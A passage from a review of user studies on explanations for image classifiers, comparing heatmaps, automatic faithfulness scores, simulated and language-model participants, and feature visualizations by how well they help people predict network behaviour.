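| Photographs | No explanation (% correct) | Heatmaps (% correct) | Training images (% correct) | Both (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, network wrong | 26 | 49 | 35 | 47 |
| Ordinary, network wrong | 27 | 44 | 32 | 39 |
| Ordinary, network right | 97 | 95 | 88 | 88 |

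Heatmaps made people much better at predicting the network's errors and only slightly worse at predicting its correct outputs. The improvement was significantly larger for natural adversarial photographs than for ordinary ones. Folke and colleagues think this is because the network tends to rely on stranger features when it misclassifies such photographs, which makes the heatmaps look odder. They say heatmaps helped about four times as much as training images on these photographs, but their coefficients suggest a little over twice as much. Showing training images along with the heatmaps did not help further.

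Even with heatmaps, people predicted only about half of the classifier's errors, which is about chance level. But they still predicted 95 per cent of its correct outputs, so they weren't guessing in general. The heatmaps seem to have made people suspicious of the photographs the classifier got wrong, though often not suspicious enough to predict the wrong label.

These results look very different from those of Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants accepted more wrong labels when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The tasks may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues showed people the network's label, so a heatmap on the main object could look like support for that label. In the prediction experiments, people had to guess the network's label, and a heatmap on the weathervane was a clue that the network might not have labeled the photograph "barn".

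In both prediction experiments, people could also see the heatmap while they answered, so it could have partly revealed the answer. Colin and colleagues' husky result is therefore better evidence that people can learn a rule and apply it to new images.

### Predicting what people will conclude

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a formula that predicts people's answers for individual photographs. They assume that people compare a heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves. Let $x$ be the photograph, $e$ the heatmap and $c$ a possible label. The probability that a person expects the classifier to output $c$ is

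$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is what people expect without a heatmap. The other term, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is higher the more the heatmap resembles what people would have marked for that label:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda(1 - \text{sim}_c)}$$

The $e$ on the right of the second formula is the usual mathematical constant. The similarity $\text{sim}_c$ is 1 if the heatmap and people's own markings have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. $\lambda$ sets how quickly the probability falls as the two become less alike.

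In one of their examples, people expected the classifier to say "toaster" until a heatmap led them to the correct answer, "quill". Suppose that without a heatmap they give "toaster" a probability of 0.7 and "quill" 0.3. If the heatmap has a similarity of 0.8 to what they would mark for a quill and 0.3 to what they would mark for a toaster, and $\lambda$ is 5, the heatmap favours "quill" by a factor of $e^{5 \times 0.5} \approx 12.2$. The probability of "quill" rises to

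$$\frac{0.3 \times 12.2}{0.3 \times 12.2 + 0.7} \approx 0.84$$

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on 89 photographs, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. One group predicted the network's labels without heatmaps, and a second group predicted them with heatmaps. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for either the true label or the alternative. The researchers used the first group's answers and the markings to predict the second group's answers. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual answers was 0.86.

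The researchers had registered the study in advance, and only $\lambda$ was adjustable, so they had little room to fit the formula to the results. Some of the correlation must come from using people's answers to the same photographs without heatmaps. But the predictions were less accurate when the researchers used a cruder measure of similarity or a curve that does not fall steadily, which suggests the comparison with people's own markings also matters.

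The formula describes what people conclude from one heatmap. It does not cover how they learn a classifier's behavior from several, as when someone notices red patches on the snow in many heatmaps and later applies that pattern to a new photograph. All three belief-projection experiments came from overlapping teams and used ResNet-50 with the same type of heatmap, so the results may not carry over to Grad-CAM or to newer networks.

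The formula can also be used to test why heatmaps fail when classes look alike. Many people would probably mark the same ears and face if asked what matters for "kit fox" and for "red fox". A heatmap would then be equally similar to both markings, the two values of $p(e \mid c, x)$ would cancel out, and people's expectations would not change. Researchers could collect people's markings for dozens of pairs of classes and check whether heatmaps help less when the markings overlap more. This would be a much better test than a correlation across three scenarios, especially if some participants also saw what the classifier had detected in the marked regions.

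## Can automatic scores replace tests on people?

Researchers who propose a new attribution method usually compare it with older ones using automatic scores, which need no participants. Three studies have checked such scores against how well people did with the heatmaps, and none found a score that reliably identifies the most helpful heatmaps. Other researchers have software do the participants' task instead, mostly for classifiers of text and tables.

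### Deleting pixels

The deletion score is a common measure of faithfulness. Software blacks out the pixels of a photograph, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records the classifier's confidence at each step. If the classifier relies on the pixels marked as most important, its confidence drops early.

Suppose a classifier labels a husky on snow "wolf" with a confidence of 0.90. One heatmap marks the snow, and another marks the dog. In this invented example, the confidence changes as follows.

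| Share of pixels blacked out | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, heatmap that marks the snow | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Confidence, heatmap that marks the dog | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The deletion score is the area under this curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f_c(x_t)\,dt$$

Here $x_t$ is the photograph with the most important share $t$ of its pixels blacked out, and $f_c$ is the confidence in the original label. If we join the points with straight lines, the area under them is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 0.21 for the snow heatmap and 0.48 for the dog heatmap. Lower is better, so the snow heatmap has the better score, as it should for a classifier that relies on snow. The insertion score instead starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the most important pixels first, so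 a good heatmap makes the confidence rise quickly.

Deletion relies on the assumption that the classifier's confidence falls because evidence has been removed. But a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training set, and that alone could lower the confidence. A variant called ROAR avoids this problem by retraining the classifier after each round of deletion, although the score then applies to the retrained classifiers, not the original.

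Using black as the replacement can also skew the score. If a classifier recognises crows by their black feathers, blacking out the feathers hardly changes the picture, so a faithful heatmap could get a poor score. Colin and colleagues note that the test favours attribution methods that use the same replacement internally. RISE is one of these methods, since it also darkens parts of the image.

### Pointing and overlap

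Another group of scores compares the heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues tested three of them. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box, with a small tolerance, and a miss otherwise. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the box matches the region where the heatmap exceeds some threshold:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the region and the box}}{\text{area in either}}$$

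If the box covers 10,000 pixels, the marked region covers 6,000, and they share 4,000, the IoU is 4,000/12,000, or about 0.33. The third score, weakly supervised localization, uses a box drawn around the marked region and counts the heatmap as correct if the IoU of the two boxes is above 0.5.

All three assume that the classifier relies on the object in the box. For the husky on snow, the pointing game would count the faithful heatmap as a miss and the misleading one as a hit. A miss could therefore mean either a bad heatmap or a good heatmap of a bad classifier. A control heatmap that marks the most conspicuous object would probably do well in the pointing game, although it contains no information about the classifier.

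These scores are also of little use for studying the classifier's mistakes. The boxes in ImageNet mark the object named by the true label, so a wrong label, such as "lorikeet" for a bee-eater, has no matching box. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore calculate the scores only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, but someone checking labels most needs help with the photographs it got wrong.

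### Comparing the scores with people's results

Colin and colleagues compared the deletion scores of the six attribution methods they tested with how much each method helped people predict a classifier's output. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. On huskies and leaves, the methods that helped people least had some of the best deletion scores. On foxes, no method helped, and no pattern in the deletion scores could explain why.

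Colin and colleagues add that focusing too much on faithfulness seems to make heatmaps less useful. Six methods in two scenarios are not enough to establish this, but the two could plausibly conflict. Methods that mark scattered pixels may score well on faithfulness because blacking out those pixels disrupts edges and textures all over the picture, and a network may depend on these. A person looking at the same pixels may not be able to tell what they have in common.

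Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people judged a label more accurately when the heatmap for that photograph had a better score. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localization. For Grad-CAM on dog images, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of images, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped with the object.

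A correlation of 0.22 means that IoU accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between photographs. Even this may have little to do with the heatmaps, since a large, clearly visible object is easier for a person to recognise and for a heatmap to cover. But the experiment could hardly have found a strong correlation, because each group made roughly 900 judgements about 450 photographs, so the accuracy figure for most photographs is based on only about two people. The result is good evidence that overlap with a box is not enough to make a heatmap helpful, but it does not show how weak the true relationship is.

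### Three verdicts on the same heatmaps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, people's performance and automatic scores for the same heatmaps. The analysis covers 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of heatmap: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backprop. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often ResNet50 classifies that class correctly. They also predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction.

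| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about photographs (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

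Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Guided Backprop had the best result on four of the seven automatic scores, including deletion. The researchers had publicly registered a prediction before collecting data that Guided Backprop would come first in both people's ratings and their performance, so expert intuition predicted the results no better than the scores did.

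Grad-CAM's lead is small and may come partly from how the explanations were displayed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps lay over the visible photograph, LIME's photographs were only faintly visible, and Guided Backprop's heatmaps had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by showing the original photograph above every heatmap.

No group worked without heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the three helped. There is some reason to doubt that they did. ResNet50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the photographs in the study were typical, a participant who assumed the model was always right would have been wrong only about 25 per cent of the time.

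Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. They tested each of the seven scores with each of the three kinds of heatmap, making 21 combinations. Twelve showed a statistically significant relationship, but by the researchers' reading, only five of these were in the expected direction. In the other seven, people's estimates were worse when the heatmaps had better scores. Only deletion and the share of the heatmap inside the box had no significant results in the wrong direction. With Grad-CAM, for example, a rise of 0.1 in that share went with estimates about 1.4 points more accurate.

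These associations are less certain than their statistical significance suggests. Each score had only 12 different values per kind of heatmap, one for each class, and the statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. If people happened to find one or two classes easy to judge, any score that was high for those classes would appear to predict people's success.

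The researchers may also have misread one of the scores, sparseness, as better when it is low. On their other measure of how concentrated a heatmap is, Guided Backprop came first, LIME second and Grad-CAM third. On sparseness, the order was exactly reversed, as one would expect if a high value meant a concentrated heatmap. If they did misread it, Guided Backprop did best on five of the seven scores, and seven of the 12 significant associations were in the expected direction. The scores would then look somewhat better as predictors, but there would be an even bigger mismatch between the heatmap that scored best and the one people performed best with.

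### The case for automatic scores

A heatmap can help people in an experiment without being faithful to the classifier. An attribution method that ignored the classifier and always marked the background would probably have helped people as much as Grad-CAM did on the husky classifier, because that classifier happened to rely on the background. The same method would mislead people about a classifier that relied on the animal, but a test with people on the husky classifier alone would not reveal this.

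The danger is greater when researchers ask people only for their opinions, since even random heatmaps got fairly favourable ratings in the age-guessing experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas. Colin and colleagues, who are critical of automatic scores, agree that a heatmap has to be faithful as well as understandable. A list of all the network's weights would be completely faithful but useless, while an explanation that people grasp at once may describe a rule the network doesn't follow.

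But deletion probably doesn't measure faithfulness well. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backprop may suit regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Yet Adebayo and colleagues had found that its heatmaps barely change when random numbers replace the weights in the network's upper layers. Guided Backprop mostly marks edges, and blacking out edges would probably lower almost any classifier's confidence. It also comes last of the three methods on the insertion score, which should measure the same property. An auditor would learn more from randomising the weights and checking whether the heatmap changes.

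Automatic scores are also cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario with 30 participants at about $50. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 methods on eight networks. At that rate, testing all 104 combinations on people in just one scenario each would cost about $5,200 and take more than 3,000 participants. Even then, tests with groups of 30 can reliably detect only fairly large differences. Automatic checks are therefore a reasonable way to discard heatmaps that do not depend on the classifier before testing the rest on people.

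### Trained agents as participants

Another way to save money is to have software do the task from a user study. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call their version SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a machine learning model, the agent, on the information a participant would see, together with the right answers, and then test it on new questions. If an agent with explanations does much better than one without, the explanations must contain information useful for the task.

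In one task, the agent had to detect a fault in the data used to train a classifier that predicted people's incomes from a table of personal details. In the faulty version of the table, 10 per cent of the high earners had their age replaced by the average age, 38. The agent saw 1,000 predictions at a time, either alone or with explanations from SHAP, LIME or a GAM. SHAP and LIME both score the importance of each feature, while a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. Chen and colleagues also gave the task to 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each kind of information.

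| Information | Agent (% correct) | People (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and SHAP | 100.0 | 67.4 |
| Predictions and GAM | 100.0 | 64.4 |
| Predictions and LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Predictions only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The agent was far more accurate than the people, but the order was the same. In another task, agents and people had to judge whether a prediction would rise if one feature increased. With LIME, agents trained on 16 examples got 94.5 per cent right, while those with SHAP, a GAM or no explanation got between 52 and 56 per cent. People got 69.4 per cent right with LIME and between 41 and 49 per cent otherwise. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. They recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test in a user study, not to replace the study.

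None of these tasks involved an image classifier. The method could work for images, with a convolutional network as the agent, but heatmaps would probably expose its main weakness, which is that an agent's score measures how much information an explanation contains, not whether a person can extract it. An agent could have learned to use the oracle heatmaps of Im, Andreas and Zhou perfectly when choosing between two models, whereas many people never worked out what the highlighting meant. The agent can also see the explanation while it answers, so an explanation that only reveals the output gets a perfect score.

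*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes replacing people with simulated agents as unrealistic for now, because cognitive biases also affect people's decisions. It recommends building models of human thinking into the simulation. The belief-projection formula by Yang, Folke and Shafto is one such model, but people must first mark every photograph, so it still requires participants.

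### Language models as participants

A large language model can read instructions and examples much as a participant does, so researchers don't have to train it for the task. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to test concept explanations of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The language model read a description of the task, a list of important concepts and, in some versions, example texts with the classifier's outputs. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts shown without explanations, as people did for images in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

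Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of classifier, texts and explanation for about $7. Concepts from non-negative matrix factorization, the technique that CRAFT uses for images, scored best with all three language models tested. Two other techniques scored worse than no explanation, or barely better, with all three. The researchers concede that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. Similar results across language models are weak evidence for this, because the models may share tendencies.

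When the language model was given the class names, explanations made no clear difference, apparently because it classified the texts itself without using the concepts. To prevent this, the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and the explanations then helped.

A follow-up led by the same first author found problems with both versions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, chose texts so that the classifier was right about half of them. A language model that always gave the true class would therefore score 50 per cent. Given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, the language model scored above 70 per cent on several collections of texts. To do this, it had to agree with the classifier on at least 40 per cent of its errors:

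$$\frac{0.7 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.4$$

The classifier and the language model probably make similar mistakes on ambiguous texts. The quality of the concepts hardly mattered. For one group of medical occupations, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it, yet both led to the same average score of 71.2 per cent. Explanations made a clearer difference when classes such as anger and annoyance were hard to tell apart.

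Hiding the class names creates the opposite problem. The researchers tested an empty explanation that just names the predicted class, for example by giving the concept "surgeon" for "Class_0". This doesn't explain how the classifier works, but it reveals what "Class_0" stands for, and it scored higher than every real method. The researchers recommend including such an explanation as a control and testing more texts that the classifier gets wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses a trained agent's score to estimate how useful explanations of text are to people, and shows the agent the explanations during the test.

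For images, the closest equivalent replaces people's ratings rather than their performance. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), models that process both images and text rated Grad-CAM heatmaps from 0 to 5 on how well they focused on the right object. The researchers also rated heatmaps for 200 images themselves, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with GPT-4o-mini's and 0.41 with Gemini's, compared with 0.35 for deletion and insertion. Changing how the heatmaps were displayed raised Gemini's correlation.

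This is useful only for finding out which heatmaps look sensible to people. The human ratings rest on the same assumption as the pointing game, so a heatmap that correctly shows a classifier relying on snow would get a low rating. The ratings also came from the people who designed the system.

Ratings may be hard to simulate in general. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared models' answers with those of 673 people who watched videos and reported their impressions. The models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another, and their ratings were too low and too close to the middle of the scale. The study did not involve explanations, but trust and satisfaction are similarly subjective impressions.

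No published study seems to have given a multimodal model the prediction task with heatmaps and compared its results with people's. Colin and colleagues have released their data and software, so researchers could run such a model through the same three scenarios. To be a credible substitute for people, it would have to benefit most from Grad-CAM on huskies, benefit from finer heatmaps on leaves, and gain nothing on foxes. A model that can already distinguish the two plant families or the two kinds of fox might classify the pictures itself, and so fail this test for the same reason as the text models.

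## How do these results compare with human tests of feature visualizations?

Feature visualizations are synthetic images that show what a single unit in a network responds to. Researchers have tested them on people much as they have tested heatmaps, and the results show which of the problems described so far are specific to heatmaps.

In most of these tests, a unit is one of the network's feature maps, the grids from which Grad-CAM builds its heatmaps. Software starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's average activation. It searches for the image

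$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}(x)$$

where $A_{ij}(x)$ is the value of the feature map in cell $(i,j)$ for image $x$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. Left alone, this search produces pictures that look like noise, so designers add rules that favour more natural-looking ones.

The alternative is to search a large collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. But if a unit responds to feathers, its top photographs will mostly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether feathers, beaks or blue sky matter. A synthetic image, by contrast, is supposed to contain only what activates the unit.

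### Choosing the photograph a unit prefers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic feature visualizations with photographs as explanations of units in InceptionV1. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine reference images that activate a unit strongly, and on the other side, nine that activate it least. The reference images were either all synthetic or all photographs. Participants then picked which of two new photographs in the middle, one from each extreme, activates the unit strongly.

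Ten people who knew convolutional networks chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

A second experiment used other units and added 13 laypeople, who did about as well as ten experts. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, they were right 64 per cent of the time if it was synthetic and 73 per cent if it was a photograph. Results were similar whether the researchers chose units at random or picked ones with especially clear visualizations, so the choice of units does not explain why synthetic images helped less than photographs.

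### Covering part of a photograph

Someone can pass this test without knowing what activates the unit. If the reference photographs show birds and only one of the two new photographs shows a bird, she can choose it without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers or beaks. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that prevents this. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

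The main experiment used 18 units from InceptionV1 and 250 Mechanical Turk workers, with 50 workers in each of five conditions. Workers saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, or no reference images. The table compares the results with those of the simpler task, including an online repeat with 260 workers.

| Task and participants | No reference images (% correct) | Synthetic images (% correct) | Photographs (% correct) |
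|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a photograph, 10 experts | about 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Choose a photograph, 23 experts and laypeople | – | 72 | 91 |
| Choose a photograph, 260 online workers | – | 65 | 84 |
| Choose a covered copy, 250 online workers | 60 | 67 | 66–67 |

In the covering task, all four kinds of reference images helped significantly, but by only six or seven percentage points, and none was better than the others. Two simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the copy with the main object less covered would have been right 63 per cent of the time, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer region. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

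### Nine networks and harder photographs

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) returned to the simpler task and tested 84 units from each of nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images.

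With photographs, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network the researchers tried them on. The researchers did not try them on vision transformers, because they did not trust the available method for making the images. Neither a larger network nor more training data made units easier to understand, and the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than InceptionV1.

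The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. The two test photographs had previously come from the extremes of the unit's range, but now the strongly activating one came from the 99th percentile, meaning it still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

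A unit might respond to something different at the 99th percentile than at the very top, in which case the reference images could not have helped. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations form one smooth distribution without separate peaks. This makes the possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit that responds strongly to dogs and slightly less strongly to cars could also produce a smooth distribution. Either way, people who had seen the images that activate a unit most knew little about its behaviour on images that activate it fairly strongly, and a developer will encounter many more of those.

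### What the two sets of results have in common

Photographs also often do as well as or better than more elaborate explanations of classifiers. In the Two4Two experiment, a plain grid of images did far better than concepts and about as well as counterfactuals, and in 2021 Nguyen and colleagues found that nearest neighbours beat Grad-CAM on ImageNet. But there are exceptions in both sets of studies. Nearest neighbours did not help people judge dog breeds, and Folke and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's errors more than training images did. In the covering task, photographs did only as well as synthetic images.

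That last result may explain why photographs do so well in the simpler task. Reference and test photographs for the same unit tend to share what usually appears with the feature, such as the rest of the bird. When both options show the same bird, these shared surroundings no longer help people choose, and photographs no longer do better than feature visualizations. However, scores in the covering task are so low that a real difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

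Synthetic images may also be too extreme. Borowski and colleagues found that these images activate units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs do. When the researchers stopped the software once an image activated a unit as strongly as a photograph does, the pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything.

The size of the benefit depends on the comparison, as it does for heatmaps. Reference images added over 30 points in the first laboratory experiment but no more than seven in the covering task, about as much as heatmaps added in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study. The 2023 study had no group without reference images and took 50 per cent as its baseline. In 2026, Colin and colleagues showed that this baseline was too low for two of the study's networks. They replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which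 give almost no information about the unit, and kept the weakly activating ones.

| Network | Original references (% correct) | Uninformative references (% correct) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 60.0 | 23 |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 80 | 53.6 | 26 |

People could still score above chance by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn and so does one of the test photographs, the other one must be right. This test serves the same purpose as the control heatmap in the husky experiment. That control did not help at all, but this one accounts for almost a third of ResNet-50's lead over chance. It also reverses the order of the two networks. Subtracting all of this may be too strict, since people who know that a unit ignores corn do know a little about it, though not what it responds to.

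The parallel is less reliable for confidence. In the first laboratory experiment, confidence matched performance. When people answered correctly, they were more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Ratings of intuitiveness were less informative. Participants rated how intuitive synthetic images were as an explanation of what activates a unit, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings varied widely and averaged close to zero, although the images clearly helped them in the task.

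The 2026 study also compared six vision transformers. Participants wrote a short description of what each feature represents and rated their confidence in it. They were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions of its features agreed the least. They also did worst with DINOv2 when they had to click on the place in a new photograph where a feature would respond. Six models are too few to establish that confidence and understanding are unrelated, but a developer who chose among these models by people's confidence would have picked one of the hardest to understand. Satisfaction ratings were a similarly poor guide to understanding in Kares and colleagues' heatmap study.

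Features may also be easier to understand if they appear in a definite place in the image. Heatmaps are much better at revealing a hospital tag than a blurred background, and Colin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Models whose features respond to small regions scored higher both when people pointed to the features and when they described them. Across the six models, the rank correlation between how concentrated the features were and how well people located them was 0.91. The 2023 study is evidence against this idea, as it found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's response was and how well people understood the unit. But the 2026 study tested combinations of units found by a sparse autoencoder instead of individual units, so the question is still open.

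### One unit or the whole classifier

In tests of feature visualizations, participants answer questions about one unit, whereas in tests of heatmaps they usually answer questions about the label. InceptionV1 has roughly 7,000 units, and recognising one of them is not enough to predict the classifier's output, even for a participant who scores 92 per cent on such a test. The same is true of recognising one prototype or concept.

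People also usually expect a classifier to agree with them about the label, but they have no expectation about an unnamed unit. Without reference images, people in the first experiment could therefore only guess, which left an explanation much more room to help. The covering task lies in between, because people can guess that the main object matters, and they are right more often than not. The large gain in the first experiment is therefore not evidence that feature visualizations are better explanations than heatmaps.

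Researchers also control difficulty differently in the two kinds of test. When they test visualizations of a unit, they can sort every photograph by how strongly it activates the unit and choose how far apart the two options are. Borowski and colleagues chose the most extreme photographs to see how well people could do at best. Researchers who test heatmaps, by contrast, often include far more of the classifier's mistakes than a user would normally see. They also have less control over whether there is a simple rule to discover, such as "check for snow".

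Scores are hard to compare across the two fields, even when two experiments ask nearly the same question. Shitole and colleagues' students judged which partly covered photographs the classifier was more confident about, and got 53 per cent right with Grad-CAM. People who judged units with synthetic images got 67 per cent right. However, the experiment with units placed the covering squares where they had the largest and smallest effects, and people did better the more the two activations differed. That may explain the whole gap, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that Grad-CAM is the worse explanation.

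There is also clearer evidence that synthetic images contain usable information than there is for some heatmaps. In both tasks with a no-reference condition, people did better with synthetic images than without. No heatmap improved people's predictions on foxes, and Grad-CAM did no better than a control heatmap on ImageNet labels. This difference is partly due to what participants were asked. A feature visualization comes directly from the unit they have to predict, while someone with a heatmap has to work out how the marked region leads to a label.

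Two conclusions still apply to both fields. The first is that results depend on how difficult the test is. The 2023 study shows this most directly because it changed the test photographs but kept the same reference images. In the covering task, accuracy also varied more between units than between kinds of reference image, just as the benefit of Grad-CAM varied between huskies and foxes. So a single score on easy cases is a poor guide to how well an explanation works on other cases.

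A new explanation should also be tested against a plain set of photographs. Photographs are easy to produce and anybody can read them. Both in these studies and in tests of feature visualizations, they have equalled or beaten more sophisticated displays often enough that comparing a new explanation only with no explanation is not sufficient. The evidence on confidence supports a weaker conclusion, that high confidence ratings sometimes agree with a test that has correct answers but cannot replace one.

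### Testing the explanations together

People who study networks often look at synthetic images and photographs side by side, hoping each will make up for the other's weaknesses. In the covering task, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than either kind alone. The blurred photographs are even closer to the heatmap experiments, because they show both what activates the unit and where it is, but they also did no better than ordinary photographs.

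The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues showed participants all three kinds of explanation on one screen. For each feature, they saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and RISE heatmaps marking where the feature appeared in those photographs. In the clicking task, where a score of 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for an ordinary vision transformer trained on labelled images. The median scores for the four newer general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv2, were between 71 and 80.

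Because everybody saw the same three panels, the study can't show which of them helped. The heatmaps may have helped most, since the task was to find a location and RISE also supplied the correct answers. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different attribution method, the scores fell, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. Testing separate groups, each with a different panel removed, would show what each panel contributes.

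Newer synthetic images may also do better than those in the early experiments, which all used a method published in 2017. *VITAL* (2025) reports that the 58 participants in its study found its visualizations easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. However, it is easier to improve on older synthetic images than on photographs.

*Sparks of Explainability* describes a version of the covering task that brings the two fields closer together. Its 174 participants judged units in the output layer, where a unit's activation is the score for a class. They were more likely to choose correctly with images from a newer method, MACO, than with images from the 2017 method. The four conditions were the 2017 method, two versions of MACO and no visualization, so the study did not test whether MACO would be more helpful than photographs. The design could easily add photographs and Grad-CAM heatmaps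 for the same class. Researchers could then compare all three explanations on one question about the classifier's output, with the same test images for everyone.
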